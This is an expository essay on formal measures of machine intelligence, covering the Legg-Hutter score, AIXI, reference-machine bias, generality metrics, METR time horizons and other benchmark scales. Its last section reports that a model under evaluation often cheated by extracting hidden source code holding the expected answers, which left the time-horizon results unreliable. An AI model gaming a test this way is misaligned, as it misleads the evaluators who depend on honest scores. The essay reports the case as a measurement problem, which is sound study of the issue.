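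The environments in E can't all have the same positive weight, because E is infinite and the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter choose weights that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests reward people for using it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next number is 58.

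Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple an environment is. The complexity K of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short program can print 0 in a loop. A typical random string of a trillion digits has high complexity because it has no description much shorter than itself. The complexity K(μ) of an environment μ is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

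Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit, which gives an environment the weight 2^(−K(μ)). On the kind of machine they use, no program is the beginning of another, and this ensures that the weights add up to no more than 1. The score of agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

An environment can be complex without being difficult. It might have thousands of rules and still give full reward whatever the agent does. Each environment's weight depends only on its complexity, whereas some later measures use how hard it is to do well in the environment.

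### Scores of particular agents

Legg and Hutter could not calculate any agent's score, but they argued informally about how agents would rank. An agent that acts at random exploits no patterns, so it scores low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, because it earns little reward outside chess, and chess has a tiny weight. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add only about 10⁻³⁰¹ to the score.

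A very simple learner should score higher than both. It keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation and usually repeats that action, so it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. A learner that also remembers earlier rounds should do better still, because it can learn, for example, that an environment rewards it only for alternating between two actions.

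Looking ahead helps too. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, sliding down in round k earns 2⁻ᵏ, resting at the bottom earns a sixteenth of that, and climbing earns nothing. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, earning about 0.05 over the first two rounds, while an agent that climbs and then slides earns 0.25.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score on the scale. He and Legg derived the score from the theory of AIXI. AIXI starts with every program that might be producing its observations, weighted by length in the same way. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes how AIXI learns by eliminating programs inconsistent with what has happened so far. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over the remaining programs.

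Suppose two programs remain, with weights of 1/4 and 1/8, so that AIXI gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Going left would earn 0.3 if the first program is correct and 0.9 if the second is. Going right would earn 0.6 if the first is correct and 0.2 if the second is. The expected reward is 0.5 for left and about 0.47 for right, so AIXI goes left, even though going right would earn more under the more probable program. No agent can have a higher score than AIXI on the same reference machine, because the score is the average that AIXI maximizes.

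AIXI isn't the best agent in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says you would not want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because agents that start with knowledge of the Earth do better on Earth. Genewein and colleagues consider such comparisons unfair, since AIXI is a learning algorithm. They would compare a trained model with AIXI after it has received the same training data.

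### Why nobody can calculate the score

Kolmogorov complexity, K, is not computable. To prove that a program is the shortest one for its output, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can determine which of those will eventually stop. The length of any program we find for an output is an upper limit on K, but in general we can't know how far below that limit K lies. The score also involves infinitely many environments, each of which may go on forever.

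AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason, but computable agents can get arbitrarily close to its score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for a version of the score that discounts later rewards. An agent could use a table of AIXI's actions for every possible history in the first k steps, then act arbitrarily. If k is large enough, the remaining rewards barely affect the score. Such a table exists, although nobody knows how to fill it in.

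Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic lookup table could score highly, because they deliberately measure only how well an agent performs and leave out the resources it uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their measure therefore conflicts with Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient optimization, and a high score does not show whether anyone could build the agent.

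### A score without a yardstick, for agents only

An agent's universal intelligence score doesn't depend on other agents, whereas a person's IQ compares them with other people and would change if everybody else became cleverer. AIXI has the highest score, but one doesn't need to know AIXI's score to define another agent's.

Only an agent can receive the score, however. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) allow that something without an objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they set this possibility aside because such intelligence would have no observable consequences.

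Formally, however, any function from histories to actions has a score, whether or not it is trying to get reward, because the goal is part of the environment. Legg and Hutter describe reward as an interpretation of the environment's state, and they say that a more accurate framework would include a separate goal system to interpret that state. One could therefore score a market or one of Arbital's "advanced nonagents" after deciding which of its outputs count as actions, much as Alexander imagined doing for a star.

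A program that ignores rewards might score far below its real abilities, even if it can correctly answer any question in English. In an environment that uses no words and rewards it for choosing left, it will never learn to choose left. Many of the simplest environments are like this, and the simplest environments count most toward the score. The score measures how well a system pursues whatever reward it receives, which is only one way of being capable.

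### Changing the reference machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, just as a book's length depends on its language. The table shows two agents in three environments, with program lengths on two reference machines.

| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Length and weight on machine 1 | Length and weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit, 0.5 | 1 bit, 0.5 |
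| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 bits, 0.25 | 3 bits, 0.125 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 bits, 0.125 | 3 bits, 0.125 |

On machine 1, the scores are

A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.525

B: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.5875

On machine 2, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.475. The agents are the same, but the second environment's description is one bit longer, which reverses their order.

The choice of universal machine can greatly change an agent's score. Any universal machine can simulate another with a suitable translation program, so changing machines adds at most a constant to every program's length. Mathematicians usually regard this as harmless, because a 100-bit translator makes little difference to the complexity of a string that needs a million bits. But the score depends mostly on the shortest programs, and an extra 100 bits can divide an environment's weight by about 10³⁰.

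Hibbard showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) that the measure can be unbiased only if the choice of universal machine is constrained. Leike and Hutter later showed how large the bias can be.

Changing the universal machine can give AIXI a score near zero. Suppose AIXI's first action on an ordinary machine is to go left. One can design another universal machine that gives a weight of 0.999 to a single environment, in which going left first means no reward forever and any other first action means full reward forever. All the other environments share the remaining 0.001 in their old proportions. On this machine, any agent that goes left first, including the original AIXI, scores at most 0.001, while any other agent, even one that always goes right, scores at least 0.999. Yet the change makes the programs for the other environments only about 10 bits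 longer, because their weights shrink by a factor of 1,000, which is about 2¹⁰.

Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. The proof uses what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior, which gives a large weight to an environment that looks ordinary until the agent departs from a chosen course of action, after which all rewards stop. An AIXI that uses this machine will follow the course as long as doing so offers more than some tiny expected reward. It can't discover that departing wouldn't stop the rewards, because everything it observes while following the course fits this environment as well as the ordinary ones.

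This can make AIXI worse than chance. If the chosen course predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same, although random guessing would get half the bits right. AIXI still has the highest possible score on its own machine, but on an ordinary machine its score can be close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg-Hutter score is entirely subjective and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

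Legg and Hutter anticipated part of the problem in 2007, when they proposed limiting the complexity of the reference machine. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. But it is hard to say which machines are simple without using another machine to measure them. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines by the length of the programs they need to simulate one another, but the calculation has no solution.

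Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural and suggest that future searches for a natural machine should exclude them. But a rough limit on complexity may not be enough to exclude them. Leike and Hutter estimate that the description of a dogmatic machine is as long as that of an ordinary machine plus the chosen course of action and a few details, and "do nothing" takes very little to describe.

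Another reply is to let agents practise before the test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, expect AIXI to do well on any reference machine if it can first train on sample environments. This seems right for the trap for agents that go left, since an agent would discover it from a few samples. But the original formula doesn't include practice. If it did, the score would measure how well an agent performs after learning about a particular machine, and a weaker agent's score would still depend on the machine.

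### Comparing agents by election

Alexander proved in his Lemma 2 that for any clever agent and any single deterministic environment, some blind agent does equally well. So no single deterministic environment tests intelligence well enough to make weights unnecessary.

The lemma doesn't cover random environments. If an environment shows the result of a coin toss and rewards the agent for repeating it, an agent that copies the result is always right, and one that can't see it is right half the time. The Legg-Hutter score is an agent's expected reward in one random environment, which runs a program picked at random, with shorter programs more likely. Choosing a suitable single environment therefore again means choosing a reference machine.

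Alexander counts each environment as a vote on how the agents rank, instead of giving it a weight. Majority voting, the obvious method, can produce a cyclic ranking. Suppose agents A, B and C finish in the order ABC in one environment, BCA in a second and CAB in a third. Then A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by the same margin, and so does C against A.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that this problem is general. Suppose a finite number of voters rank three or more candidates, and we want to combine their rankings in a way that respects unanimous preferences and decides between any two candidates using only how voters rank those two. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one voter always gets their way, can do this. In Alexander's election, the candidates are "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equally intelligent". A dictator would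 be a single environment whose results decide every comparison, and Lemma 2 shows why that is unacceptable.

With infinitely many voters, there are methods without a dictator. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that they correspond to free ultrafilters. An ultrafilter is a list of the winning groups of voters that follows four rules:

- The empty group never wins.
- A winning group still wins if more voters join it.
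- The voters who belong to both of two winning groups also form a winning group.
- If a group doesn't win, everyone outside it does.

The third rule prevents cycles in the ranking. If A beats B in one winning group of environments and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment that belongs to both groups, and by the third rule those shared environments also form a winning group. With finitely many environments, the same rule keeps producing smaller winning groups until only one environment is left, which is the dictator. With infinitely many, this need not happen, and an ultrafilter in which no single environment wins alone is called free.

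Alexander's election uses a free ultrafilter, so no finite set of environments can affect the result. An agent that loses to another in the first million environments but wins in all the others counts as more intelligent. No one can live long enough to observe enough environments to settle the comparison. By contrast, a few simple environments can decide the Legg-Hutter score.

The election doesn't remove arbitrary choices either. If A wins in every even-numbered environment and B wins in every odd-numbered one, some free ultrafilters favour A and others favour B. Alexander mainly wanted to prove general theorems about comparing agents, rather than to rank real ones. One result led him to think that if rewards can be negative, the comparison should depend on how averse to risk we are. He leaves open whether his theorems also hold for more practical measures.

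### Approximate tests

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes a test intended to work for machines, animals and even extraterrestrials without favouring humans. The test would estimate an agent's performance from a random sample of environments, with rewards arranged so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

Legg and Veness used both ideas in a working program. They generated environments by choosing a program's symbols at random. Each particular n-bit program has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so simple programs appear more often, and an ordinary average of the agent's scores approximates the weighted one. This also avoids calculating K. The earlier C-test did calculate a form of complexity, and finding it for a single 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs.

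"An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" uses a reference machine that runs BF, a language with eight instructions, plus an added instruction that produces random symbols. It discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round, which removes most of the problem of programs that never stop. Instead of limiting total reward, it uses fixed-length episodes with rewards between −100 and 100. The first bit of each program determines whether the rewards' signs are reversed, so random behaviour scores zero.

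Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by an agent that only tracks each action's average reward, then three versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning how good each action is in each situation. An approximation of AIXI scored highest. It learned slowly and did relatively worse in shorter episodes, while the other agents kept the same order.

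The ranking also held under small changes to the machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 tape symbols instead of 5. Legg and Veness offer this as a partial answer to Hibbard. They had expected a fairly simple and natural machine to give sensible results, and BF was the first and only one they tried, though they acknowledge that this is a single data point. All the changes were variations on BF, and all the agents were general learners built for this kind of problem, so the test might be much less stable with a different machine or more varied agents.

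Results for humans suggest that the choice of environments can matter a lot. Legg and Veness describe experiments in which Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and a simple form of Q-learning in small environments with three, six or nine states and random transitions between them. People did no better than the algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect that such random patterns suit algorithms better than people. Their explanation is plausible, and it is a reason to doubt that removing human concerns from a test makes it neutral.

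### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but they reject using Occam's razor to weight those environments. They object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. Simple and complex things coexist throughout the universe, such as particles and galaxies, or cells and mammals.

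The criticism that "simple" is vague is only partly fair, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a universal Turing machine. Any remaining disagreement about what is simple is about which machine to choose.

Their other objection is harder to answer. Some bias towards simplicity is unavoidable, since weights with a finite total must eventually become tiny for nearly all long programs. But the weight doesn't have to halve with each extra bit. One could give equal weight to all environments with programs up to a million bits long and reduce the weights only for longer programs. Legg and Hutter defend halving on the grounds that it rewards agents for using Occam's razor, which they regard as part of intelligence.

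Dominitz and Manski have a practical reason to doubt this. They study missing data, such as the opinions of people who don't answer surveys. Suppose 67% of people respond and 60% of those support a policy. The simplest assumption is that everyone else has similar views, which gives total support of 60%. But if we assume nothing about the others, support could be anywhere from 40% to 73%. Asking more people won't narrow this range if the response rate stays the same.

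A score that gives more weight to simple environments would probably favour an agent that assumes the answer is 60%. Dominitz and Manski would consider it more intelligent to report the range, or to narrow it only with defensible assumptions. A defender of the score could reply that an agent has to act on something, and that it can learn from its mistakes if later rewards reveal them. But in many of the cases that concern Dominitz and Manski, no one ever learns the missing facts. For example, we can't observe how a patient given one treatment would have done on another.

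### DeepMind's use of the score

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score to support their informal distinction between AGI and ASI. They treat intelligence as a continuum, with human-level AGI at one point, ASI much higher and AIXI at the upper end. They don't specify a threshold for AGI or ASI because they only need a large difference in score between the two. They say their use of the score is "not literal" and that it helps them think about what happens as the range of tasks grows.

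Scoring an agent over all computable environments is a reasonable way to explain why intelligence need not stop at the human level. The score also supports Genewein and colleagues' claim that AIXI will eventually outperform any more specialized algorithm as the range of tasks broadens. But many of the theorems about AIXI no longer apply if the tasks are limited to those of human interest. Genewein and colleagues also expect the abilities of real systems to be uneven, so the score could rise smoothly while progress on particular tasks is erratic.

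But the score doesn't establish where any actual system is on the continuum. Nobody knows the score of a human, a current AI model or the teams of experts that an ASI must outperform, so the working definition still compares the system with people. A single continuum also assumes a choice of reference machine. Each machine has its own AIXI at the top, and an AIXI from one machine can be near the bottom on another. On the machine with the left-hand trap, no agent has a middling score, so the scores don't form a continuum at all.

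### What an uncomputable score contributes

Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it with the definition of a random sequence. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant computable regularity. We can't check a sequence for every regularity, so we apply a limited set of statistical tests. If we defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all while following a simple pattern. Similarly, someone could build a program that did well on any fixed list of benchmarks and badly elsewhere. Legg and Hutter think it is better to define the ideal clearly and then improve the tests.

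Legg and Veness used the score to develop a procedure for generating tests automatically. Leike and Hutter used it to prove exactly where the definition is vulnerable, which a purely verbal definition would not have allowed.

Whether an infinite sequence is random in this sense doesn't depend on which universal machine one uses, so the different tests all approximate the same thing. The order of two agents, however, does depend on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because one can always construct an environment that rewards the second agent and punishes the first. A machine that gives this environment enough weight will put the second agent ahead. So if two agents ever earn different rewards, each ranks higher on some machine, even when one is AIXI and the other acts at random.

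## Measuring capability by the difficulty of tasks instead of by comparison with others

The universal intelligence score ranks agents differently on different reference machines. Another approach is to arrange tasks by difficulty and find how far up the scale a system can get. A weightlifter's result is a number of kilograms, which stays the same however other lifters perform. To score general capability in a similar way, we need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on who has attempted the tasks.

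### Why g describes a population

Psychologists have had a measure of general intelligence for more than a century, but it depends on differences between people. Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. From these correlations, psychologists infer an underlying general factor, or g. If each of ten tests correlates at 0.5 with each of the others, a single component accounts for 55% of the variation in people's scores.

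That 55% describes the group as a whole, and a group with a strong g can still include a few extreme specialists. Psychologists also estimate g for individuals, but the estimate only shows where a person stands relative to the others, not how evenly the person's successes are spread across different tasks.

If a thousand identical copies of an AI program took the ten tests and gave the same answers, their scores would not vary, so there would be no g, whether the program had solved everything or nothing. Test designers leave out questions that everybody or nobody can answer because those questions also produce no variation. This makes sense when comparing people, but it removes the questions that would show where a superhuman system's ability ends.

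Item response theory, a standard statistical method for analysing tests, has a related limitation. It estimates people's abilities and the questions' difficulty from the same results, so both estimates depend on who took the test.

AI researchers have tried to discourage specialization by testing systems on ever wider sets of tasks. But Hernández-Orallo (2019) pointed out in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that it is unclear whether the methods that perform best are also the most general. AI systems also have no natural population, so there is no clear way to choose which systems to include when calculating g.

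### Capability and generality as separate quantities

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure of generality for individual agents. It begins with two agents, a and b, that each answer 62.5% of the questions in six tasks correctly. Sorting the questions by difficulty makes b look more general, because b does consistently well on easy questions and fails as they get harder, whereas a fails every question in one subject, however easy. Comparing scores by task gives the opposite impression, because a gets a similar score on every task while b fails two tasks completely.

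They therefore call a system fully general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system solves. Its capability Ψ is the area under this curve, and M records how far along the scale its successes lie:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Both integrals start at difficulty 0. Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the system's successes. If the system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing above it, this average is exactly half its capability. Spread, S, measures the departure from that pattern, and generality, Γ, is the reciprocal of spread:

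S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

The table applies the formulas to three systems on a scale from 0 to 10. For system Y, Ψ is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and M is 0.5 × 50 = 25, so S is √(50 − 25) = 5.

| System | Tasks it solves | Capability | Average difficulty of successes | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | All up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Y | Half at every difficulty up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
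| Z | None up to difficulty 5, all from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All three have the same capability, but we can predict exactly which tasks X will solve if we know how difficult they are. For tasks below difficulty 10, knowing the difficulty doesn't help us predict whether Y will succeed. Y might be a specialist that always succeeds at half of these tasks, or it might succeed at every one of them half the time. The formulas don't distinguish between these cases, although anyone who wanted to use Y would need to know which it was.

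Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also argue that generality is a good use of limited resources. Suppose that solving a task takes as many units of resources as its difficulty, and that every task earns the same reward. A system with 10 units could solve one task of difficulty 10, or four tasks with difficulties 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Measuring capability by difficulty partly solves the problem of weighting. It gives equal weight to each unit of difficulty, regardless of how many tasks there are at that difficulty. If a list contains 99,000 tasks that each involve lighting up an asteroid, and all have difficulty 3, they affect the curve only at 3. They would still outweigh the other tasks at that difficulty, but this doesn't affect the score of a fully general system like X, which solves either all the tasks at a given difficulty or none. The more general a system is, the less its score depends on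 how someone weighted the tasks.

The formulas require only a record of which tasks the system solved, so the system doesn't have to be an agent. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues apply them to image-recognition networks as well as to people. One could score a market in the same way, without identifying a central decision-maker or attributing a goal to the market.

Guessing can still produce absurd results. Someone who flips a coin to answer yes-or-no questions of difficulty up to 10 will be right about half the time, which gives them the same capability as X. If the questions had no upper limit of difficulty, their capability would be infinite. The area under the curve must be finite, so an examiner has to subtract the score expected from chance or ask questions that are almost impossible to guess.

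### Results for people, animals and programs

To compare tests with different ranges of difficulty, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues convert spread to a normalized generality γ between −1 and 1. If q is the greatest difficulty in the test, then

γ = ±√(|Ψ(q − Ψ) − S²| / Ψ(q − Ψ))

with a plus sign if S² is less than Ψ(q − Ψ) and a minus sign if it is greater. System X scores 1, Y scores 0 and Z scores −1.

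In one test, 496 people attempted 23 mazes in which they had to find the route that collected the most dots. Their average γ was 0.31, and about 13% scored below 0, meaning they failed more often on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation in the results, so the group had no strong g, although some members were very general.

The metric also identified specialists among 12 computer programs that took a letter-series test alongside 48 people. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability but less generality than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series but failed simple ones with a different kind of pattern. A third program, MagicHaskeller, was not designed for letter series but was close to the middle of the human range in both capability and generality.

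Spearman had suggested that g is weaker among more able groups, which would imply that a system that is both very capable and very general is hard to build. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found little sign of such a trade-off. The correlation between capability and γ was 0.03 for the mazes and 0.36 for the people who took the letter test. It was 0.92 in a comparison of humans, macaques and neural networks at recognizing objects, but they warn that the test's narrow range of difficulty may have caused this. None of these tests covers close to the whole range of intellectual work.

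A result for rats suggests that the metric could also help identify poor measures of difficulty. Ten rats had to tell a new odour from ones they had smelled before, with up to 72 odours to remember. Most of the rats had low generality because the number of odours did little to predict whether they would fail. It seems more likely that the number of odours is a poor measure of difficulty for rats than that the rats were specialists.

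The choice of difficulty measure can also change which system ranks first. In one test, 419 programs classified iris flowers by species, and two measures of difficulty produced different rankings from the same answers. When a flower's difficulty was the number of its ten most similar flowers that belonged to other species, a neural network had the highest capability. When difficulty was the number of conditions a decision tree needed to check before classifying the flower, a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, ranked first.

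### Difficulty as the resources a solution needs

The letter-series test measured difficulty by the computing resources a solution requires, whereas people often judge it by how many others have failed. The test used a measure called Levin's Kt. Each program that produces the solution has a total, which is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it runs for. Kt is the smallest of these totals.

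For example, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps gives a total of 30. A blind search, which uses no information about the problem, could run all possible programs side by side, giving longer programs less time. It would reach the 20-bit program's answer after roughly 2³⁰ steps, or about a billion. Kt is therefore approximately the logarithm of the number of steps a blind search would need. Kt doesn't refer to any person or AI model, but the blind search is itself a very simple reference solver, which anyone can specify exactly.

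Kt also agreed fairly well with how difficult people found the letter series. The 48 people had an average γ of 0.45, so they mostly failed on series that a blind search would take longer to solve. This is encouraging because the difficulties came from a calculation, and nobody had to adjust them to fit the results.

The measure is harder to apply to most other tasks. If the task is to say whether an unproved mathematical conjecture is true, the shortest program that prints the correct answer is trivial, because it only has to print yes or no. The difficulty is in knowing which, so the solution also has to include something that lets us check it, such as a proof. Letter series avoid this problem because the program has to reproduce the letters in the question before it continues them.

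A task's difficulty also depends on what the solver already knows. A blind search would have to reconstruct the French language before it could write a letter in French, while a French speaker needs only a few minutes. So the scale has to specify what a solver may start with, much as Genewein and colleagues limited their human experts to the technology of 2010. It also has to specify the reference machine, because changing the machine could shift a task's difficulty by 100 bits, while the best letter-series programs had a capability of only about 12.

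Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, but calculating it generally takes about as long as the blind search. At a difficulty of 100 bits, a computer running a trillion steps per second would need about 40 billion years. For hard tasks, we usually have only an upper limit on Kt, from the best known solution.

The choice of resource also matters. If we measured difficulty in joules, lighting up asteroids would be among the most difficult tasks, and the Sun would have enormous capability. We can therefore define difficulty without reference to a human solver, but only after choosing the resource, the machine and the starting knowledge.

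### Human time as a yardstick

The best-known measure of AI progress by task difficulty comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not how long the model itself works.

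METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve for each model. If p is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the model's ability and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). Suppose that the odds of success halve whenever the length doubles. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours would then succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

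Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error.

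The time people need to complete a task is a unit everybody understands, and it makes very different tasks comparable. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the clear trend in METR's results suggests that it is measuring something real. But some simple spatial reasoning tasks that take people very little time are hard for AI, and AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people extremely long. METR also reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length therefore decided most of the results among tasks of similar length.

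*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, comparing how difficult each task was for AI with how long it takes humans. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rose fairly steadily with human time outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

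They also found that predictions improved on 11 of 12 measures when every model had the same slope, β. A steep curve corresponds to high generality, so this suggests the models were about equally general on METR's tasks. However, there may have been too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model. METR also publishes an 80% horizon for each model. The smaller the ratio of a model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon, the steeper its curve.

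METR expanded its tests again in November 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concerns abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

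Results are quite different on the ordinary work of an AI company. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. The October figure implies a 50% horizon of two or three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

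Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate AI's ability to do real research tasks. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figures may include weaker models and the hours are estimates. But METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A time horizon describes a model's performance on a particular collection of tasks, and we can't infer general capability from it.

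### Other yardsticks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, into a single scale. Like item response theory, it estimates the abilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks together. In the usual form of this method, a model of ability C gets the following expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones:

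score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test, as long as other models took enough of the tests to link them. But the scale is defined only by the models and benchmarks. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a single index value has no meaning on its own. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch can combine more kinds of test than METR because it doesn't tie the scale to anything external, but that its numbers are harder to interpret. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. That was above the trend from before GPT-6 Astra, but we can't tell from the score what the model can do.

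In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measure AI against a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapt human psychological tests to AI. Each domain counts for 10%, and a system that matches the adult in all of them scores 100%. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Models did well in areas that depend on knowledge but very poorly at storing long-term memories.

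A total of 57% could mean 57% in every domain, or 100% in five domains and 14% in the other five. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists based largely on how test results vary among people. Abilities that nearly all people share may not show up as separate domains, even if AI systems lack them. This doesn't matter much for comparing AI with an adult, but the definition can't rank two systems that both reach 100%.

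Demand scales measure difficulty as several quantities. In *General Scales* (2025), Zhou and colleagues rate each test question separately on demands such as reasoning and background knowledge, using written descriptions of the levels that a language model applies to large numbers of questions. One can then plot a system's success against each demand to predict how it will do on new questions. For example, a system that handles high demands for knowledge but only moderate demands for reasoning should fail a question that requires little knowledge but a long chain of reasoning.

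The levels on a demand scale don't depend on which systems took the test, so demand scales are closer to kilograms than the Epoch index is. But the levels are defined by descriptions that people have to write. People can describe the reasoning in a difficult proof because they have seen one, but it's hard to know how they could describe reasoning two levels above anything a person has done.

These measures therefore treat a system that solves every task in the test very differently.

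| Measure | What sets the scale | Result for a system that solves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Levin's Kt | The shortest and fastest program | At least the difficulty of the hardest task |
| METR's time horizon | The time skilled people take | Longer than most of the tasks, but with no reliable upper limit |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | The results of other models | A number that depends heavily on prior assumptions |
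| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | 100% |
| *General Scales* | Written descriptions of demands | The highest level described |

The entry for the Epoch index follows from how the index estimates ability. If a system answered every question correctly, the ability that best fitted its results would be infinite. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version with better-justified margins of error. A Bayesian model starts with assumptions about which abilities are plausible, so it would give a finite score to a system that answered everything correctly, but those assumptions would largely determine the score.

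### Where the measurements give out

METR reached the limit of what its tasks could measure in 2026, and it warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used in the first half of that year. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR obtained three very different horizons from the same runs, depending on how it scored those attempts.

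METR's standard method counts them as failures, which gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Each way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting it as a failure can underestimate the model, which may have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats skill at exploiting the test as skill at the task. Discarding such attempts, which seems more neutral, left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a high time horizon.

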